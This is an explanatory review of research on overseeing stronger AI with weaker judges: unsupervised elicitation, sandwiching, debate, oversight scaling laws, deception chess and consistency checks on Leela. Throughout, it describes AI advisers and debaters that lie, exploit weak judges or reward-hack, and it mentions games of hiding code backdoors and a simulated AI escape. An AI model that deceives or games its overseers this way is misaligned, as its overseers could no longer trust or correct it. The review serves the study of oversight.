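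Judging solutions to hard problems may be easier for a model than writing them. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found that a mathematics model finetuned only on easy problems did worse at writing solutions to hard ones, and that training only on hard problems likewise hurt performance on easy ones. Kordi and colleagues report that the same study found reward models trained on easy problems can transfer to harder ones.

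*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) doubts that such transfer will be reliable on research tasks that people can't judge well. Writing also has no answer key, but people can tell good writing from bad, so models can learn to write well from direct feedback. Their skill at writing is therefore not evidence of transfer from easier tasks.

### Training without any labels

*Unsupervised elicitation* goes further and draws out what a model knows with no labels from people or other models. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* introduced a method called *internal coherence maximization* (ICM), which searches for a set of true/false labels that fit together. Each set gets a score:

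U = α × (sum of the log probabilities of the labels) − (number of contradictions)

The model assigns each label a probability given all the other labelled examples. The weight α balances the two terms. Without the penalty for contradictions, labelling everything "true" could score well.

The search starts from about eight random labels. At each step, the model labels one more example, and the program resolves any contradictions and keeps the change if the score rises. The program sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but less often as the search goes on. The model then trains on the finished labels.

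Each figure in the table is the accuracy of a Llama 3 model after training. The comparison uses correct labels, except on Alpaca, where it uses labels from human annotators.

| Task | ICM labels | GPT-4o's labels | Comparison labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: is this solution right? | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA: is this answer true? | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca: which response is better? | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% |
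| Blog posts: which author is male? | 79.7% | 77.0% | 80.5% |

Five human annotators scored only 60% on the blog posts, so the method brought out an ability that people lack. It failed on a task designed to be impossible, where the better of two poems was always the one containing the word "sun". Nothing pointed the model to that rule, and its accuracy was no better than guessing.

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* that even simple methods score well on these datasets. Prompts containing examples with random labels recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and prompting with many correct labels. Reusing the model's own predictions as examples, while removing contradictions, recovered 83% to 100%. Some of the original prompts also ended in a stray space, which lowered the simpler methods' scores.

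TruthfulQA had a more serious flaw. The rule for detecting contradictions used the correct labels to determine which answers must share a verdict. If one answer in a group was obviously false, the rule revealed that the others were false too.

The gains also depended on small training sets. When the team increased the training data from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, finetuning on correct labels gained around ten percentage points. The unsupervised methods gained less or nothing, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy. The team also had trouble reproducing ICM. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before it had labelled 256 examples, and someone with no correct labels could not have known when to stop.

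Reinforcement learning without labels can fail in a similar way. A common version rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that rewards based on a model's own confidence strengthen whatever it already prefers. Accuracy improves as long as confidence matches correctness, but every such method eventually collapsed, whatever the settings. According to *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), the reward keeps rising while accuracy falls, and in extreme cases the model gives the same answer to every problem.

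### Datasets built to be less favourable

The standard datasets are unusually easy for these methods. Typically, half the examples are true, every example has a definite answer, and truth is the most noticeable difference between examples. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues built datasets that lack these properties. They tested prompting methods and *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. Some probes used no labels, while an easy-to-hard probe learned from labelled statements about which of two things is larger.

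Each GSM8K problem came with a right and a wrong solution, and the team added a distraction to one of them at random. When the distraction was a character in the prompt agreeing with the solution, most methods lost more than ten percentage points. They usually lost less than five when it was extra punctuation, and less than two when it was a change of tense.

Natural distractions hurt the methods more. For political statements, the prompt was a question about whether each claim was factually correct, but nearly every method produced labels that matched the claim's political leaning better than its accuracy. Only combinations of many probes avoided this, but they failed on a similar test with online comments.

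The methods also had to pick out malicious computer commands after training on data that was 99% or 100% safe. No method trained on this data exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe, which didn't use it, reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. The unsupervised methods had done poorly even with balanced data, which the team's summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), attributes partly to distractions such as answer length.

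On GSM8K, imbalance hurt two kinds of unsupervised probe when all the training solutions were correct, but when all of them were wrong, the probes did as well as usual or better.

The last dataset mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, which have no factual answer, so a good method should make uncertain predictions about them. Some methods separated right from wrong solutions with an AUROC above 0.8, but all methods made predictions about the opinions that were about as confident as those about the mathematics, or more so. One prompting method classified every politically liberal answer as correct.

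These results may even overstate how well the unsupervised probes work. Such a probe finds a direction in the activations but not which end means "true". The researchers chose the end that gave the higher AUROC, which requires knowing the correct answers. On the other hand, the mix of mathematics and politics is artificial, and some methods failed on it because they learned to tell the two subjects apart.

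Canavan and colleagues warn that failures like these could stay hidden in actual use. If a developer used such a method to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice, the developer would have no correct labels to reveal that the method was detecting something else. The team did not test finetuning or weak-to-strong methods, so it is not known whether the confidence loss would fail on the same datasets.

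## Non-experts judging a model's answers to exam and reading questions

In most of the experiments so far, the weak supervisor was a small language model. A person in that role can ask the strong model to explain itself, notice when it contradicts itself, or look something up, and a set of labels doesn't capture these abilities.

### Sandwiching

To test whether this helps, researchers need a task that the participants can't do well but that someone else can still mark. In 2021, the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called *sandwiching*, in which the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe three roles:

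- The *non-experts* can't reliably do the task, or judge the model's work on it, without help.
- The *model* has most of the necessary knowledge but doesn't reliably use it as the non-experts want.
- The *experts* can judge the results, and they take no part until the end.

The non-experts may use the model however they like, but they can't consult the experts or anything the experts have written. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a model trained on both good research and nonsense. Once they think they have succeeded, doctors check the advice. Everyone would be in roughly this position with a model more capable than any expert, except that no one could tell them afterwards where they went wrong.

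Bowman and colleagues simplified this design by letting participants talk to the model but not train it, and by replacing the experts with an answer key. The key makes scoring easy but limits the experiment to questions with one correct answer. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) keeps the expert. A non-expert steers a model through an open-ended software task, and an expert judges how well the final document matches what the non-expert wanted.

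### The 2022 Anthropic experiment

Bowman's team at Anthropic used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, whose exam questions often require specialist knowledge, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of short stories about 5,000 words long. An educated adult can answer the QuALITY questions after 15 to 30 minutes of reading, so the team allowed only five minutes. Participants therefore had to rely on the model, a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters that had the whole story in its input.

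Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited five people for each task. Each person answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it. They rated their confidence in each answer and saw the correct one immediately afterwards. The team excluded one person per task who scored well above the model without help (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY) and so did not fit the role of non-expert.

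| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, answering directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 reasoned attempts | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, combined vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The combined vote gives more weight to confident answers. The expert figure for MMLU is only a guess by the dataset's creators, while the QuALITY figure comes from people with no time limit. With these figures as the ceiling and unaided people as the weak supervisor, individual participants who used the model had a PGR of 0.55 on MMLU and 0.63 on QuALITY.

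On MMLU, participants found it useful to ask the model for facts and definitions before the question itself. They also turned each option into a separate true-or-false question and restarted the conversation between questions to see whether the model would contradict itself. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and searched the story for them.

Participants were still too sure of some wrong answers. At 99% confidence, the highest the scale allowed, the combined vote was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. Excluding the two strongest participants also made the model's help look more valuable, since the unaided averages would have been 62.6% and 56.7% with them included.

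### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) investigated why the participants had done so well. They reanalysed transcripts of the assisted conversations from both tasks and from a replication that Bowman's team had run with a stronger model.

On MMLU, participants tended to do worse in longer conversations. They sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they didn't. In the replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. In the original experiment, participants did best when they sent no messages. On QuALITY, conversation length made no difference.

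Recchia and colleagues suggest that many MMLU participants answered a question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each. A participant who knows 40 of the answers and guesses the other 60 has an expected score of 40 + 15 = 55. The model gets 60% right, both on the questions the participant knows and on the rest. If the participant keeps the 40 known answers and copies the model's for the others, the expected score is 40 + 36 = 76. That is higher than the participant's 55 or the model's 60, although the participant has not checked any of the model's answers and has accepted all 24 of its wrong answers on those 60 questions.

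The same calculation fits the actual MMLU results. People who knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 57% alone, as the participants did. If they instead accepted the model's direct answers to the questions they didn't know, they would score 75.6%, close to the actual 75.4%. The high score is therefore no evidence that participants could spot the model's mistakes. It doesn't prove that they used this strategy either, and the transcripts don't show whether they did, because harder questions could lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers.

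On QuALITY, the calculation predicts 72%, below the actual 76.8%. *Confirmation Bias* (2026), the conference version of the paper, notes that the strategy would have been little use there because participants had no time to read the story. But they could check the model's quotations against the text, which is closer to real oversight.

The strategy's advantage over the model alone is the share of answers the person knows, multiplied by the model's error rate on those questions. In the example, this is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percentage points. If the model is right 95% of the time, the advantage falls to two points. On questions that nobody can answer, it is zero.

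Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, measured how much people could still add to a newer model. More than 420 people and GPT-5-mini answered questions from nine sources, including the harder part of QuALITY. Without one source that was too easy for the model, GPT-5-mini scored 68.9% and a majority vote of the people scored 49.9%. The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect choice between the two answers would have scored about 78%. Choosing by confidence scored only 69.3%, because the model was about as confident when wrong as when right.

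The team then showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, for the questions on which it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The model scored 37.7% on the same questions, a difference of less than one question out of 122. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model's suggestion was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, but the smaller rise was not statistically significant. An earlier study of fact-checking, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), found that people were more accurate than the model when it was unsure, so the benefit may depend on the task.

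### Checking an answer that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues also ran two new experiments with questions that participants were unlikely to know the answers to. The questions each had two options and covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The model answered 75% of them correctly, and participants knew it was usually but not always right.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each. For each question, they guessed an answer, which was right about 56% of the time, and then discussed the question with a version of GPT-3.5. Half of them first read arguments that the model had written for both options. After the discussion, participants scored 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have got by accepting the model's original answer every time.

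Participants who had read both arguments scored 73%, and the others scored 69%. The arguments helped mainly on the questions the model had got wrong. The two groups together answered 72 of these 192 questions correctly. In 20 of the 72 cases, however, the model supported the right answer during the conversation.

The second experiment gave participants more time and access to outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. Half of them also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up to check its answer. The group with suggestions scored 73% and the other group 74%, which is not a significant difference.

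Experts thought that only 39% of the suggestions for questions GPT-4 had got wrong would help a non-expert find the right answer. A separate group of ten people did their research without seeing any AI answer and also scored 73%. Two of the ten scored higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment.

Doing their own research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Several participants wrote that they trusted the answer because they had found nothing against it. The effect persisted after the team introduced a bonus of $15 per correct answer partway through the study.

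People who weighed the evidence correctly would, on average, lose confidence in wrong answers as they researched them. The rise in confidence is therefore a bad sign for oversight that relies on people checking a model's work. But GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 of the questions, and the online sources for those may have been unusually hard to interpret.

### Debate before a weaker judge

Participants often failed to find the facts that would have exposed a wrong answer. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, a second model looks for those facts. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge reads the arguments and decides. The method is meant to favor the honest model because it can expose its opponent's lies.

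Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with language models in every role in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). They turned nine datasets into two-option questions and compared debate with consultancy and direct answering. In consultancy, a single model argues for a randomly assigned answer, and the judge questions it. In direct answering, the judge gets no help. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The judges were the same model and three weaker ones, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemma 7B.

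Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every type of task. This is a low bar, because a consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Direct answering was harder to beat:

- On three reading tasks, only the debaters could see the text. Debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest.
- On five text-only tasks, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly and made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse than when they answered directly.
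- On questions that included images, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, debate made no significant difference.

The reading results are less encouraging than they look, because the experiments made the task artificially hard by hiding text that the judges could have understood. All the judges did best when they received the text and saw no debate. The debaters could quote from the text, and a program confirmed that each quotation was genuine, so a debate could succeed just because someone quoted the decisive sentence. By contrast, someone reviewing a million lines of code already has every line but has trouble understanding what they do together. The five-minute limit in the 2022 QuALITY experiment was similarly artificial, since more time would have removed the difficulty.

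Kenton and colleagues also tested models arguing for the answer they would choose, as they would in normal use. A model with no opponent usually convinced the judge, whether it was right or wrong. When the model had an opponent, judges caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones. Debate may therefore be most useful where mistakes do serious harm, even if it does not raise overall accuracy.

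The 2024 study only prompted models to debate, whereas the original proposal is to train them, with the judge's verdict as the reward. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews later attempts at such training. In one, training with a weaker judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In another, debate training led to less reward hacking, where models game their reward, than ordinary AI feedback did.

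Carro and colleagues also ran new experiments with 507 people. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known developments in science and technology, and neither side could see a hidden text. Each participant chose between two statements, read one debate and chose again. The team arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

| | Before | After |
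|---|---|---|
| People who read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People who read one side's case | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups voting after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but the final score was only 57.6%. Guessing would give 50%, and with roughly 100 people per experiment the standard error is about five points, so the score is not clearly better than chance. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group and had more room to improve. Votes weighted by confidence scored higher, which suggests that several judges may be worth the extra cost.

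AI judges had mixed results. After reading debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Using a weaker model in place of a human judge, as Kenton and colleagues did, may therefore give a misleading picture of how debate would work with people.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has the models work together, instead of competing, to reduce their disagreement to a few simple points that a weaker judge can check.

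### Comparing methods of oversight

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how the balance between overseer and model changes as both become more capable. They treated oversight as a game and gave each language model two Elo ratings, one for overseeing and one for defeating oversight. They compared these with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' responses.

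In debates on TruthfulQA, more capable models were better judges but no better at winning as debaters. The pattern was similar on two of the three other datasets. This is promising because it suggests that a good judge can cope with very capable debaters, but the questions did not get harder as the models improved. As Recchia and colleagues point out, the stronger judges may have done better simply because they could answer more of the questions without the debate.

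Engels and colleagues also estimated how well oversight would work in a chain where each model oversees the next, as in bootstrapping. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply, and three steps that each work 80% of the time succeed together only 51% of the time. More steps make each gap smaller but add more chances to fail. The team calculated the best number of steps for a final model rated 400 points above the first overseer:

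| Game | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden killer | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in code | 10.0% |
| Stopping a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is barely better than no oversight, because a judge who picks a side at random wins half the time. Random players almost never win the other games, so debate's large apparent lead over them is misleading.

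Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that a judge's accuracy is the wrong basis for comparing debate with other methods. They imagine a method called OpenTrust, in which the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer to more than 90% of a sample of GSM8K problems, so a judge using OpenTrust would be equally accurate with no oversight. Accuracy depends on how truthful the model already is, as well as on whether the method would catch it lying.

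Their alternative measures how much a method rewards honesty. The researchers have the model argue for the true answer, then for the false one, and record how strongly the judge believes it each time:

agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability the judge gives to the true answer when the model argues for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge gives to the false answer when the model argues for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference log p(true) − log p(false) is about 0.29, and the model does better by arguing for the true answer. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the difference is 0 and the model gains nothing by being honest.

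When two identical debaters speak simultaneously, the judge sees the same debate whichever side the model argues. The new measure is then equivalent to scoring the judge's belief in the right answer, so earlier debate scores are still meaningful on their own. Comparing them with accuracy under consultancy is a problem, because there the conversation depends on which side the model argues.

In a small demonstration with 100 GSM8K problems and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, debate had the highest score difference of any method tested. Consultancy did worse than having the judge work alone, possibly because the conversation gave the consultant more chances to mislead the judge. The score difference is measured using models that lie when told to, as human advisers do in some chess experiments. A model with its own reasons to deceive might lie more skilfully, which could make the score difference smaller.

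## Chess players advised by experts who may be lying

Someone who relied on advanced AI would have to make many decisions in a row, often before learning how the earlier ones turned out. A chess game reproduces this on a small scale, whereas a debate ends in a single verdict. A weak player can take advice from strong players on every move without knowing who is honest, and the result of the game gives some idea of how well the player used the advice.

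### A friendly or hostile oracle

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposed a test in which chess players get advice from experts who may be lying. An *oracle* is an AI that can affect the world only by sending messages. Some researchers hope to use a powerful AI this way before they know whether its goals match ours.

In the proposal, the player receives one oracle at random at the start of the game, either a friendly one that wants the player to win or a hostile one that wants the player to lose. Both kinds play far better than the player and the opponent. The player knows the odds of getting each kind, which are bad enough that always following the oracle's advice would be worse than always ignoring it.

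Miller and colleagues wanted to know whether a player in this position should ignore the oracle. If not, they asked whether a friendly oracle would have to limit itself to moves the player can understand, and whether allowing questions or longer messages would help. They also asked what happens as the gap in skill grows. One important result would be the probability of friendliness below which players ignore the oracle. A threshold of 40% would be worse news for AI safety than one of 20%.

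Chess suits these questions because programs already play better than any human, yet the rules make it clear who has won. An oracle's advice on curing cancer would be much harder to score.

At first, all the participants would be programs. The player and the two oracles would train together, while the opponent would train separately by playing against itself, so that it never adapts to players who have an oracle. Humans could later take the player's place. To check whether the player uses the advice, the experimenters would have it choose a move before seeing the advice, then let it keep that move or switch to one an oracle suggested.

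Players can follow advice without judging it. Suppose a prize is behind one of ten doors, and only an oracle knows which. A guess succeeds 10% of the time, so a player should follow the oracle even if it has only a 15% chance of being friendly. A chess player in a nearly lost position also has little to lose by following advice blindly. Miller and colleagues therefore suggest tracking the player's estimated chance of winning.

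A friendly oracle also has to earn the player's trust, and another game with doors shows that this can be impossible. The player opens two doors in turn, with the oracle's advice before each. One door hides a large prize, one a small prize, and the rest nothing. A friendly oracle points to the large prize first, but a hostile one never would, because it could not do enough harm afterwards to offset the player's gain. Finding the large prize therefore proves that the oracle is friendly.

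Now suppose one door hides a trap that takes away far more than the large prize is worth, but only if the player opens that door second. A hostile oracle would give away the prize to gain the player's trust, so good advice no longer proves that the oracle isn't hostile. Chess resembles this second version because one blunder can undo twenty good moves.

### The Deception Chess games

In October 2023, a member of the online forum LessWrong called Zane proposed a version with human advisers. A weak player faces a stronger opponent and gets advice from three players who are stronger than both, but some of the advisers are lying.

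The advisers could not use chess engines. Zane wanted them to explain their reasoning so that the player could judge it, and they might not understand an engine's reasons. Zane also ruled out test games between the advisers, because people cannot test a plan for advanced AI on another world before using it on this one. Other members objected that test games are hard to distinguish from debate, since two advisers arguing over what follows a move are already playing out part of the game.

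In *Deception Chess* (2023), Zane described the first game. The player, Alex, played at roughly 800 to 900 on the US Chess Federation's scale, and the strongest advisers at about 1500 to 1600. Alex's opponent was Komodo 12, a computer player that Zane estimated at 1200 to 1300. Zane was the honest adviser, and Adam and aphyer were lying. Alex and the advisers talked in a group chat for about two and a half hours.

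The liars began with good advice to build trust. At move 17, Adam suggested a pawn move that turned out to be White's first big mistake, and Zane failed to foresee the reply. At move 21, Zane recommended an active queen move. The other liar, aphyer, also thought it was the best move, so he invented a worry that the queen might get trapped. Alex chose a quieter move instead. Engine analysis later showed that the queen really could have been trapped, so the lie saved Alex from a serious mistake.

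Komodo then played badly, and Alex won. But Alex thought, with 70% confidence, that aphyer was the honest adviser. Near the end, everyone had distrusted a good suggestion from Zane because it involved a sacrifice. Miller and colleagues had already noted that a friendly oracle's best moves may look strange to the player.

Alex concentrated on judging the moves rather than the advisers, and found this much easier than thinking of good moves unaided. aphyer had planned to betray Alex later, but the game ended before he could do much damage.

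The player in the second game, Max, was new to chess. The advisers were rated about 1900 on Chess.com, and the opponent was Komodo 10, officially rated 1400. Again, one adviser was honest and two were lying. Max sometimes misread the notation, and on move 15 he pushed the wrong pawn.

At move 22, with time running short, one of the liars suggested taking a rook. The honest adviser insisted that this was a horrible blunder, but Max took the rook at once, lost his queen and was checkmated on move 34. He said afterwards that he had been sure this liar was lying. He hadn't realised there were two liars, but once he knew, he correctly named the other with 90% confidence. Alex, by contrast, had won despite misidentifying the honest adviser.

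### What two games can show

Zane organised only these two games. They show that a weak player can win despite two lying advisers, and that a beginner can follow disastrous advice while an honest expert objects. They don't show how often either happens, or how much the lying mattered.

Neither player played a comparison game without advice or with three honest advisers. Based on Zane's estimates and the Elo formula, Alex's expected score against Komodo is about 9% without help, and the strongest advisers' is about 85%. The win suggests that the advice helped, but Komodo's poor play could also explain it. The two games also differed in the player's experience, the advisers and the opponent, so they provide little evidence about the effect of a wider gap in skill.

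An experiment would need about 93 games with liars and 93 without to have the usual 80% chance of finding a statistically significant result if the win rate fell from 70% to 50%. Each game would take four people two and a half hours, for a total of around 1,900 person-hours. One reader suggested games of 20 to 30 minutes, but Zane replied that advisers need time to explain and players need time to weigh the advice.

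Another reader suggested using an opponent weaker than the player. A win would then prove little, but a loss would be stronger evidence that bad advice had done harm.

### The player who confused the notation

Max's trouble with the notation led to a dispute about what the second game had tested. Some readers thought it had tested basic competence. A beginner who keeps misreading moves would lose even if every adviser were honest, just as someone who has never programmed would struggle with a difficult programming task whatever help they had. These readers thought the experiment should require some minimum skill, since nobody would ask such a beginner to align an advanced AI. Zane agreed that the confusion was unintended and a poor match for the real problem.

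The opposing view was that today's experts may understand the skills needed to align a superintelligence about as well as a beginner understands chess notation. People also make simple errors in code and algebra, and these could ruin a project even if the advice is trustworthy. Good advisers should expect such errors and prevent them, for example by pausing the game to explain the notation. If an honest adviser can't do this because the player suspects a trick, the experiment has shown a way that distrust does harm.

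Both sides have a point, and a control group would separate the two effects. If beginners with three honest advisers also lost, basic confusion would be enough to explain the losses. Any further drop when some advisers lied would measure the effect of deception. In Max's game, the notation probably wasn't the main problem, since an adviser had recommended the capture that lost him the game. But the confusion may have used up time he needed later.

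### How much one move reveals

A player has to judge the advisers by individual moves to decide which one to trust. A reader of the proposal argued that this may be almost impossible, depending on how skill shows in chess.

If every move in a 30-move game mattered equally and involved some luck, the effect of a difference in skill would grow in proportion to the number of moves, but the effect of luck would grow only in proportion to its square root. A whole game would therefore separate two players √30, or about 5.5, times as well as one move. Identifying the better of two players from one move when their ratings differ by 300 points would be about as hard as doing so from one game when their ratings differ by 55 points. With a 55-point gap, the better player is expected to score only about 58%, counting a draw as half a win.

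Alternatively, strong and weak players may choose equally good moves most of the time and differ mainly at a few decisive moments. One decisive move could then reveal nearly as much about a player's strength as a whole game, while an ordinary move would reveal almost nothing.

*How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026) provides evidence for the second picture. Keren had two copies of Stockfish, reduced to a rating of 1500, play each other, while a full-strength copy rated 3190 could occasionally choose a move for White. Each score in the table is an average over a million games, with a draw counting as half a point.

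| Moves chosen by the strong engine | White's average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.515 |
| One, at a random moment | 0.512 |
| Five, at random moments | 0.585 |
| One, at a well-chosen moment | 0.705 |
| Two, at well-chosen moments | 0.822 |

One well-timed move was worth about 140 rating points by the Elo formula, while five moves at random times were worth about 50. Keren studied only helpful moves, but a hostile adviser could presumably do most of its damage at one or two moments, if the player accepted the advice.

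Scoring advice by averaging over moves is misleading because a single blunder can decide a game. Suppose an honest adviser recommends the best move on 21 of 30 turns, and a liar does the same except for one decisive blunder. Their scores are 70% and 67%, a difference well within the noise. To separate them, the score would have to weight each move by how much it changes the expected result.

Chris Land, a chess master, designed a variant that compares each recommended move with a hidden best answer, which the player learns soon afterwards. He warned that against a reasonably strong opponent, almost any human advice can look deceptive. He also pointed out that a liar can recommend a weak move over even weaker ones and never mention the strong alternative, in which case every comparison the liar makes would be true.

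A test can also use a single decisive position, so that the player can't judge advisers by how their earlier advice turned out. Richard Willis tried this in *AI debate* (2023), writing the arguments for both an honest and a deceptive adviser himself. One reader questioned both and trusted the deceptive one with 75% confidence. The reader's chosen move left White worse off by about two pawns, while the honest adviser's move would have put White ahead by two. After studying the position with an engine, the reader said they would never have found the refutation in a real game.

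In another position, three readers gave answers, and all chose the weaker of the two recommended moves, including one rated 2100. But Willis admitted the moves were close in strength, so this was a poor test. The reader he had fooled in the other position said they couldn't reliably check lines of three or more moves.

### Controlled studies of good and bad advice

Experiments on human players have mostly used honest advice. Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do* describes one in which about 300 players from 55 countries played full games with reliable AI advice. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) recruited 20 club players to test advice that accounts for the mistakes people are likely to make on later moves.

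*Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) studies deceptive advice using language models in place of people. Four copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro played as a team against Stockfish at a strength of 2200. On each turn, they received four possible moves of varying quality, discussed them and voted. In some games, one copy, chosen afresh each turn, argued for a weak move while pretending to help.

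The table gives the median evaluation of the final position over 20 games, in hundredths of a pawn. A positive number means the group had the better position. A model playing alone scored 0.

| Group | No warning | Warned that one member might be lying |
|---|---|---|
| Four honest members | +198 | +46.5 |
| One weak but honest member | +91 | +64 |
| One liar, early strategies | −116 | +72 |
| One liar, strongest strategies | −284.5 | +145 |

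A liar did far more damage than an honest member who played badly. Warning the group helped when there was a liar but seemed to make play worse when there wasn't. The evidence for this harm is weaker than it looks, because the significance test combined the quality of play with how long the models thought before voting, which the warning increased. Oddly, warned groups did better with the strongest liar than with no liar at all. With only 20 games per condition, chance may explain part of both results.

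The study also supports the idea that a few moves matter most. With the strongest liar, the group still chose the best move on 61.5% of turns, down from 69.1%, but the final position was almost five pawns worse. However, all the members except the weak one were copies of the same model, so the experiment doesn't test the gap in skill that Miller and colleagues had in mind.

Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran a similar test outside chess. Six frontier models had to find a safe download, avoid scams in online listings and choose a secure fix for some code. GPT-5, which had the right answers, advised them without revealing whether it aimed to help or mislead them. Good advice raised their average success rate by 19.9 percentage points, to 91.1%, and malicious advice lowered it by 40.6 points.

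These figures give a rough threshold for when to listen. If *p* is the chance that the adviser is friendly, advice helps on average when 19.9*p* is greater than 40.6(1 − *p*), which means *p* must be above 67%. This assumes the models would respond the same way if they were told the odds, but they might be more careful.

The models could often tell good advice from bad when asked. In a follow-up test, they rated each suggestion before acting on it, and their average ratings were positive for good advice and negative for malicious advice. Robinson and colleagues then used such ratings to keep a running estimate of how helpful the adviser was, and weighed this estimate against the model's own ability to do the task. This helped the models recover from malicious advice while keeping most of the benefit of good advice.

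## Testing chess models by their contradictions and explanations

Someone who can't judge an adviser's moves, like the players in the deception games, can still notice when the adviser's claims contradict each other or the reasons given don't fit the move. Neither check requires knowing the right answer, so both might work on a system more capable than any human. Researchers have tried both checks on chess models.

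### Rules that a chess engine's evaluations must obey

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine that plays far better than any person. People can see that it wins its games, but they can't tell whether its evaluation of a particular position is right. They can, however, identify pairs of positions that must have the same value, whatever that value is. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested Leela on four rules:

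- If a player has only one legal move, the position is worth the same before and after it.
- If there are no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing.
- If White and Black swap positions, their chances swap too.
- If a player makes the engine's recommended move, the evaluation should hardly change, because it is supposed to assume best play.

Leela's evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The team tested three of the rules on 400,000 positions from master-level games. Testing rotation and reflection requires positions without pawns, which are rare in such games, so the team generated 200,000 random ones. The table gives the share of positions in which two evaluations that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

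| Rule | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Sides swapped | 0.4% | 0.01% | below 0.01% |

A difference of 0.5 is large. Ignoring draws, it is the gap between an even position and one that a player wins three times out of four. The rotation figures are higher partly because the team compared several versions of each board and kept the largest difference.

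One of the worst contradictions comes from a master-level game with Black to move. Leela recommended moving a rook to e8 and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After that move, Leela put Black's chance at 0%. If the move was Black's best, Black's chances should have stayed about the same. It was a blunder that gave White an opportunity to checkmate. A beginner could spot this contradiction without understanding the position.

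When Leela searched eight times as many positions before giving an evaluation, its violations of the recommended-move rule fell by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered the positions with the largest contradictions, found up to nine times as many large contradictions as random sampling did among the same number of positions.

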